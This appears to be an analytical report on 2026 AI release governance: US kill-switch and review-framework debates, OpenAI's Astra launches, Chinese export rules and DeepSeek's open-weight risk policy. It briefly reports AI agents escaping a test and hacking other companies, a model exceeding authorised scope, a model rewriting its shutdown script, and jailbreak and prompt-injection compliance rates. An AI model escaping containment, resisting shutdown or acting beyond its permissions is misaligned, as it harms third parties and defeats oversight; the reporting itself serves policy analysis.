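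The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes treating a jailbreak like an ordinary software flaw. The government would describe the jailbreak to the company in confidence and give it written notice, a fixed period for repairs and a right of appeal. This suits hosted models, because the developer can update its filters for every user at once, but it would not help with open weights.

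In July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the cybersecurity agency CISA order developers to build in ways of slowing, suspending or shutting down their systems, according to CyberScoop. The immediate cause was an OpenAI agent that had broken out of a test and hacked another company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 shows that a developer can already disable a hosted model for its customers within hours, but stopping an agent that has reached other people's computers may be much harder.

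On August 3 five senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent nine questions to six senior officials. In their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they asked which standards and legal powers the administration would use to restrict a model, who would decide, and whether independent experts could take part in testing. They asked how a company could see the evidence, answer it and appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They also asked what legal basis officials have when they request changes to a model, even informally, while threatening export controls, and how the government records such requests. Answers to these last two questions would show how far Anthropic's new filter was the company's own choice.

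The senators argued mainly that customers who fear losing an American model without notice may choose a Chinese one. Their letter cites a Chinese laboratory on the US export blacklist whose share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order. The rise reflects investors' expectations, which are weaker evidence than customers switching. Still, the worry is reasonable, because a business that had built its software around Fable 5 learned in June that it could lose the model in an afternoon.

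The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their first question was about the public process and standards under the executive order, but the White House did not publish the framework it finalised that month.

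## August–November 2026: launches under an unpublished review framework

On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models that President Trump's June executive order called for. An unnamed official confirmed the framework was ready by the August 1 deadline but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests and the threshold for a covered frontier model, but not the framework. The official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone".

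Staff briefed companies at the White House the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Nolan also wrote that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but the White House announced no agreement and no company has described one publicly.

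OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* relayed a Politico report that they wanted developers to be able to run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference. The White House reportedly accepted this. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the same companies had not seen the framework's details before the briefing. Both reports can be true if officials changed the text after the companies read the draft.

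### What the framework reportedly contains

Axios published the fullest description, relying on several unnamed people who knew what officials had said at the briefing. The table separates their account from the order's provisions.

| Subject | Best available account | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Executive order |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Executive order |
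| Models covered | Closed, state of the art, with national-security risks | Unnamed sources |
| Version submitted | As close to public release as possible | Unnamed sources |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access | Unnamed sources |
| Reviewers | Officials from several offices | Unnamed sources |
| Threshold for cyber abilities | Classified | Executive order |
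| Names of trusted partners | Unknown | None |
| Sharing with foreign governments | Unknown | None |
| Legal basis | Unknown | None |

The limit on employees is the least certain item. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not say whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would make it a rare restriction on internal deployment. But the order calls for rules on confidentiality and insider risk while the government has a company's model, and Axios mentioned secure storage and access logs in the same passage. The limit may therefore apply mainly to government employees, to stop them leaking a valuable product. That reading would also fit better with the promise about A/B testing. Even if Nolan is right, the limit would last at most 30 days, and a company may have used the model internally for months before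 submitting it.

Testers should learn more about the product customers will get from a near-final version than from an early one, such as the version of o1 that the American and British institutes tested in 2024. But once a model is nearly ready to sell, the company has little time to fix what testers find and more to lose from a delay.

The sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The secret threshold may resolve that ambiguity for hacking abilities, but a developer that hasn't seen it can't tell in advance whether its model qualifies.

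The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on security grounds, because a review before release would be most useful for models that nobody can recall afterwards. The framework reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer them for review. The administration had been promoting American open models since 2025, which may be enough to explain the exemption. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the briefing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). There is no evidence that the meeting affected the text.

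Axios could not find out whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved. That autumn, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reportedly did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and later tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2. At least one foreign government body therefore still had early access to American models, but outsiders can't tell whether the framework permits this, leaves it to the developer, or did not apply.

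### Seven withheld pages

On August 7 the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on September 1 it sued four federal agencies for a faster answer. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) interprets the 30 days as exclusive access for the government. If that is right, private evaluators and foreign institutes would have to wait until the period ended. Protect Democracy also argued that secrecy hampers safety research. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed reports on the attack within about six weeks, but nobody outside the process could tell whether the federal review tested for such behaviour.

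The government replied on October 30 that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which ran to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which links to the government's index, reports that one record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government withheld the records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. As of early November, the government had published none of the framework's text.

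The agencies withheld the document under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged government communications. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the text later, or part of it may reveal the secret threshold. If only part is secret, one would expect them to release the rest, but the agencies said they could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The third exemption mostly protects advice and internal debate, so it looks like a weak reason for withholding a finished policy that officials had already explained to companies.

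Another withheld record is a draft executive order on AI security dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing. According to the index, it includes a discussion of legal authorities between the national cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Officials apparently considered their legal powers early on, but they have not told the public which law the framework is based on.

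### GPT-6 Astra

Astra would meet almost any version of the reported definition, because it was closed, at the frontier and unusually good at hacking. On August 7, three days after the White House briefing, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, which was still unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On August 18 the company said it had also paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release.

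OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on September 1 and began releasing it on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen that group through a programme called Daybreak.

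OpenAI's own rules explain most of these restrictions. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and the pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. The dates also make a full federal review of a near-final model unlikely. To give officials 30 days before the first organisations received Astra, OpenAI would have had to hand it over on August 4, the day of the briefing. But the company was still changing its controls and interrupting training later that month, so a version from August 4 was probably not close to final. Officials may have had a later version for less time, or tested Astra under OpenAI's existing agreement with CAISI, which doesn't depend on the review framework.

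No public evidence shows that federal review delayed Astra or determined who could use it. In June OpenAI had openly blamed the government for the limited release of GPT-5.6. It would have had the same reason to do so in September, because customers who dislike a restriction can complain to Washington if they know the government is responsible. OpenAI is not known to have reported a government request to limit Astra's release, which is modest evidence that there was none. However, the framework includes nondisclosure terms, and outsiders don't know whether these stop companies from mentioning such requests.

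### Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon more broadly than OpenAI restricted Astra. OpenAI withheld particular abilities and planned to give paying users the rest of the model within days. When Google announced Argon on September 30, it limited the whole model to selected cybersecurity partners and did not say when paying customers would get access. Like Anthropic with Mythos Preview, Google cited the risk of misuse and wanted to give defenders a head start.

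Argon's launch closely resembles the partner stage in the June order. But Anthropic's partner release came before the order existed, so the resemblance doesn't show that officials helped design Argon's launch. Google probably did show them the model, since, according to Forlini, it said in July that it had made an earlier model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, available to the government before release. It is unknown whether officials asked Google to change anything about Argon or approved its partners. A shortage of computing capacity could also have made a small launch convenient.

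Critics on both left and right nevertheless describe the federal process as licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the June export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every later developer. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to leaving such decisions to a president with a record of punishing opponents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also wrote of a "de facto licensing regime". That description fits GPT-5.6, for which OpenAI publicly acknowledged a government request. It is harder to establish for Astra and Argon, because outsiders cannot distinguish a company that changes its plans for fear of an order from one that follows its own judgement.

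### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had promoted the original Astra as its best-aligned model, meaning the one that best kept to its users' instructions and limits. However, Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* noted that the original Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

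The June order's tests measure how good a model is at hacking, whereas the reported problem with GPT-6.1 was that it might act without permission. A model could have this fault and still score below the threshold for a covered frontier model. If a model scored above the threshold but behaved well, restricting access to trusted users would make more sense than cancelling the launch.

No known account attributes the decision to a federal request. Political pressure may still have contributed, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had probed government websites, and it had paused training and other work with its most capable models. Another incident after a public launch would have hurt the company, but it would have had commercial reasons to avoid one even without regulatory scrutiny. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from a newspaper report about internal tests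 that outsiders cannot examine.

The day after that report, six companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems without permission, so they address the reported fault in GPT-6.1 much more directly than the order's hacking tests do. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

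The Accord is not known to have changed any release that autumn. Companies and officials set dates for its main steps only on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and aimed to hold their first board committee meetings by January 31, 2027. A committee that insists on repairs could delay a later model. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal policy. Its report was due within 120 days, in early February. There is no evidence that Clayton's appointment affected a launch either.

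### Whether secrecy favours the largest developers

On September 9, more than two dozen organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's work on AI but asks it to develop the review process openly. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). They argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful laboratories, because officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Stan makes the same argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

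A company that has seen the rules could gain an advantage by planning its tests and launch dates around them, and it may be able to suggest its own customers as trusted partners. Campus Technology adds that large developers already have security teams and government contacts. Developers of open models told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the reasoning behind evaluation results would stay secret too, so a company that loses out could not learn why.

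But the framework's burdens also fall on the leading developers. Open models are exempt, and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it. The two developers whose launches Washington had interrupted in June, Anthropic and OpenAI, were among the largest. Some people told Nolan that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up. The argument is therefore strongest for a smaller company with a closed model just below the frontier. It may soon need review, but it has not seen the rules and cannot know when they will start to apply. Publishing the procedure would remove much of this disadvantage without revealing the classified tests.

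Critics also accuse large developers of exaggerating danger to hold back cheaper rivals. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, and a July Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about Chinese open models. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found the timing of calls to slow AI development "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating several AI companies, had also warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

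Loke and von Thun accept that many of the companies' worries are sincere, and some of the dangers are well documented. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, doubted that modifying open-weight models to stop refusing harmful requests helps security researchers enough to outweigh the risks. But the best-known cases in 2026 of AI models breaking into other companies' systems involved closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Although these cases are good evidence that frontier models can be dangerous, they do little to show that open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

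The framework doesn't look like the result of a successful campaign against open models, since it leaves them alone. The companies' other choices are a better guide to their sincerity. OpenAI gave up a planned product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is much stronger evidence of concern about safety than a warning about Chinese models that requires no sacrifice and may win it customers. But shelving Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's advice on regulating its competitors is disinterested.

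## 2025–2026: how Chinese developers and Beijing decide what to release

For most of 2025 and 2026, China's leading AI companies let anyone download models that were expensive to train. By December 2026, several had begun to withhold some of their work, and the Chinese government had proposed rules on which models could leave the country.

### Why Chinese companies published weights

Chinese developers were close behind the American leaders and needed foreign users to trust them. According to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026), publishing weights and designs won them that trust, along with worldwide use and recognition, but meant giving up revenue. For example, a German manufacturer that would never send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines.

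Openness also helped with hiring. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology changes fast. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. A shortage of chips makes it hard for a company to serve many customers itself, and in February 2025 DeepSeek temporarily stopped selling API credit because it lacked server capacity. Releasing the weights eases this problem because people who download them supply their own chips.

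DeepSeek had been publishing weights since 2023, and the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 encouraged the practice by calling for support for open-source AI. But official support looked less secure as the models improved. In July 2026, Shen reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be close.

### R1 and the inauguration

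DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that the innovation was real but the timing was "political in nature". He compared the timing to that of Huawei's launch of a new phone in 2023, during talks over American export controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, the same day R1 was released, so senior officials already knew of him.

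Chinese New Year explains the date at least as well as Allen's reading does. The holiday fell on January 29, which gave Chinese companies a reason to launch before the long break, and Moonshot AI announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. DeepSeek had already previewed R1 in November and released V3, the model on which it built R1, on December 26. Allen's reading is possible, but it rests on the coincidence of dates and the comparison with Huawei. No public document or named witness shows that DeepSeek or an official chose January 20 because of the inauguration.

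### Travel and chips

There is better evidence of state influence over researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information then reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits reduce what foreigners learn from conversation, but they didn't stop DeepSeek from publishing. In September 2025 *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper on R1, which gave more detail about training than the original version.

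Officials may also have delayed a model by promoting Chinese chips. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train R1's successor on them, failed repeatedly and went back to Nvidia chips for training, which contributed to a missed launch in May.

The evidence for V4, which DeepSeek released in preview in April 2026, is weaker. In February, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, early access to the model so that Huawei could adapt its chips to it. This shows that DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers a head start, but not that it held V4 back until their chips were ready or that an official asked it to.

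### Beijing's draft export rules

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. China also used the list to protect its technology in 2020, when it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

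The draft would restrict exports of the weights, source code and other core technology of two groups of models. The first group is models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. The second is models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Moonshot's Kimi K3 meets the first group's size threshold.

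Under Beijing's draft rules, installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but serving foreign customers through an API would not, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order against Anthropic in June restricted that kind of remote use. The draft would let Chinese companies keep selling API access abroad while giving the government more say over who receives the models themselves.

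The draft is more lenient towards open weights. It exempts open-source technology already in the public domain, and the ministry promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. But a new model isn't in the public domain until its developer publishes it, so a company planning a first release would still need to know whether it requires a licence, and the government could later stop granting licences automatically.

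The ministry began collecting information before the rules were final. ChinaTalk found that companies had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies from the day of the announcement, including exports already under way. It also found that no earlier revision of the list had included such a requirement. Licensing Chinese technology to someone abroad is one trigger for registration. An open-weight licence arguably does this for every foreign user at once, though it is unclear whether officials read the rule that way.

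A ministry spokesperson attributed the AI controls to the risk of attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. That risk explains the proposed ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, but not why a model's popularity should determine whether it needs a licence. The top-ten test makes more sense as a way to protect a national asset. The draft also covers solar and biomedical technologies, in which Chinese companies are increasingly competitive, which supports that interpretation.

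### The distillation dispute

American companies accused Chinese rivals of copying models that weren't available to download. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed accounts they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. Neither company published the records.

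In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the accounts to the companies using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other firms. Some of the requests it linked to DeepSeek were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. Such text is useful for training a reasoning model.

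Anthropic linked only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 1% of the total, compared with more than 13 million to MiniMax. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models. Well-chosen exchanges could still have improved a particular skill, but the figure isn't evidence that DeepSeek got most of its models' ability from Claude. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic matched accounts to companies, and Anthropic used the findings to argue for stricter chip controls, which it already favoured.

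DeepSeek denied deliberate copying, at least for the model underlying R1. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* includes the company's statement that the web pages it collected contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them intentionally. This is plausible, since such text was common online by 2024. The statement doesn't address Anthropic's later accusation, which concerned accounts that someone had to set up on purpose. When the White House accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in April 2026, the Chinese government called the charge groundless.

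The dispute gave American developers another reason to hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI had done so before R1, and it expanded its summaries in response to R1's openness. Anthropic let users read the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but replaced it with summaries in Claude 4 that May, saying this helped prevent misuse. Google made a similar change to Gemini the same month, and programmers complained that they could no longer find the source of errors. Neither company cited DeepSeek as the reason when it made the change.

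### American tests of DeepSeek's models

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

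The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, an updated version of R1, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American ones. Whitford (2025), in *DeepSeek has seen global surge despite model risks, US CAISI analysis says*, noted that downloads of the models had still surged.

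In May 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro on hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, using some private questions, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

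DeepSeek neither paid for CAISI's tests nor could stop them, but CAISI had a stake in the competition between the two countries. Its mandate included promoting American AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first report as proof that American AI "dominates". Such a bias would probably affect the choice of tests more than the scores. CAISI tested for Chinese propaganda but not for claims favoured by Washington. It also ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, without any filters that DeepSeek applies online, whereas the closed American models came with their developers' protections. Part of the gap in security may therefore reflect how the companies release their models.

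The scores deserve more trust. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests on the same weights. CAISI also reported V4's low cost, a result that didn't suit the US government. DeepSeek agreed that it was behind, and its estimate of the gap differed from CAISI's by only a few months.

DeepSeek had published little about the risks of its models. In December 2024 it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found similar to those Western companies had made in Seoul. The signatories promised to test for severe threats and to be open about frontier models. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported that the company had tested for such risks internally without announcing the results. Experts cited by DIGITIMES attributed this discretion to Beijing's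 wariness about AI risks and companies' fear of damaging market confidence. Such discretion was common across the industry. According to the Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (Actualno), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

### Training models to be worse at hacking

In the autumn of 2026 Chinese companies began to announce limits on what their models could do. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Moonshot wrote that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute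 frontier of cyber capability".

By this measure the model still completed about nine-tenths of what the unrestricted version could, and it beat its predecessor. No outsider had verified the results. Removing the data has one clear advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because stripping out refusals doesn't recover a skill the model never learned. A user with suitable data could still train the model in that skill.

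Tencent took the same approach with Hy4, which it released on November 4. It kept only defensive cybersecurity content in the training data and filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Defenders use these skills too, so the filter probably makes Hy4 less useful to them.

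Alibaba reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its latest flagship Qwen model and kept its weights private, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Safety may have been one reason for withholding the weights, but Alibaba also earns money by selling access, and it had already kept top models such as Qwen2.5-Max closed in early 2025, when hacking was a smaller worry. It kept publishing smaller models, including one in early December. Z.ai instead changed its release process, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

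Ding and Anderson connect the reductions to the draft export rules, but the dates make it doubtful that the draft's publication prompted them. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared, and Tencent released Hy4 less than three weeks after it. Filtering training data has to start well before launch, so both companies had probably begun before October 16. They may have known the rules were coming, or reacted to the same events as the officials. That October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

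### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but set conditions under which it would withhold them. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, or resist changes to their goals.

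DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading models available only through controlled access. It will do this separately in each of the four areas, because a model that is mediocre overall might still be unusually good at, say, biology.

| Level in a risk area | Ability | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
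| L2 | At or above that model, but below the closed frontier | Safeguards, analysis against red lines and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

Putting a DeepSeek model online doesn't automatically qualify it for download, because each needs separate approval, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) says that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

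Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model as downloaders would run it, without the filters that surround its online service. In an evaluation of V4 Pro published on November 25 by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek had commissioned the evaluation, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). Concordia was therefore evaluating a client's model, whereas CAISI had a national interest, but Concordia still published a result unfavourable to DeepSeek.

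The levels move as other companies release models. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 90. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2. Once DeepSeek publishes it, the best open score becomes 70, and a later model that scores 68 is only at L1. Small increases in capability could add up to a large one with little scrutiny. DeepSeek partly anticipates this problem, since 程 reports that its risk estimates must record both a release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the danger.

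American secrecy could lower the upper limit. If DeepSeek can't test a model such as Mythos 5.2, it may have to define the frontier by a weaker public model, and its own models would then reach L3 sooner. It could instead use the scores that American companies publish, which would raise the limit again.

The red lines depend on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek promises that each release will have a model card summarising the test results and explaining the decision, but it doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts, but nothing in the published accounts indicates that they can vote. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that voluntary promises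 like these will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

Withholding weights might serve DeepSeek's commercial interests, because customers would have to pay for the online service. It would also fit Beijing's draft rules, which favour selling access over handing over the model. DeepSeek's future choices could help distinguish these motives from safety. A model that leads the world in mathematics but is weak in all four risk areas would be at L1, and the policy would give no reason to keep its weights private. If DeepSeek withheld such a model, commercial interests or government influence would explain the decision better than safety.

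## December 2026: the undisclosed cryptographic discoveries

On December 2, 2026, the day before DeepSeek set conditions for publishing its weights, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in use. Until then, arguments over release had mostly concerned who could use a model, but in this case the companies and the government also withheld what the models had found.

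### What the discoveries could affect

Public-key cryptography, which GCHQ discovered in secret in the 1970s, lets two computers agree on a temporary key for a session. Websites also use it to sign data so that browsers can check they have reached the real site. Both uses rely on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and offers similar protection with shorter keys.

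Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers, replaces them with problems that should be hard even for a large quantum computer. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, published standards that include ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

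Organisations have reason to switch before anyone can break the old systems. A spy who records an encrypted conversation today also records the public part of the key exchange. If the spy later solves the mathematical problem behind it, they can work out the session key and read the recording. Suppose a ministry sends a message in 2026 that must stay secret until 2041. If the ministry upgrades in 2028 and an attack becomes practical in 2033, the upgrade won't protect that message. Replacing signatures is less urgent in this respect, because forging one lets an attacker impersonate a website from then on but doesn't reveal old messages.

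### A weekend of rumours

Researchers heard about a new result on lattices after an MIT workshop in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). On Friday, November 27, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked on X to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group. This set off speculation about a breakthrough, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Weis then said that his post was not an announcement and that the group was independent of Anthropic.

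Anthropic published four papers on Monday evening, with results from unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods, meaning it is faster once the keys are large enough. For example, if an old method needed 2^n steps for a key of size n and a new one needed 2^(n/2 + 1,000), the new method would be faster only when n exceeded 2,000.

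At the key sizes people use, Anthropic's method is much slower than existing attacks. Reviewers told NPR that it would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic still considered both standards among the strongest available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, the more efficient kind that both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

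The review group, 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic had shown the results to several of them beforehand, but the group went beyond the company's reassurance. It expected others to improve the attack soon and asked NIST to standardise more systems based on different mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The papers are public, so other cryptographers can check the argument, but nobody can test the attack because the machine it requires doesn't exist.

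The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". An early statement that the lattice result threatened no system in use would have revealed little, but Anthropic could not have given the same assurance about all its cryptographic research. Anthropic said the published results had no practical consequences, which is true as far as anyone knows. NPR concluded that fears of a finding that could defeat modern cryptography had "proved unfounded". Two days later, the NSA announced discoveries that affected systems in use.

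### The official statements

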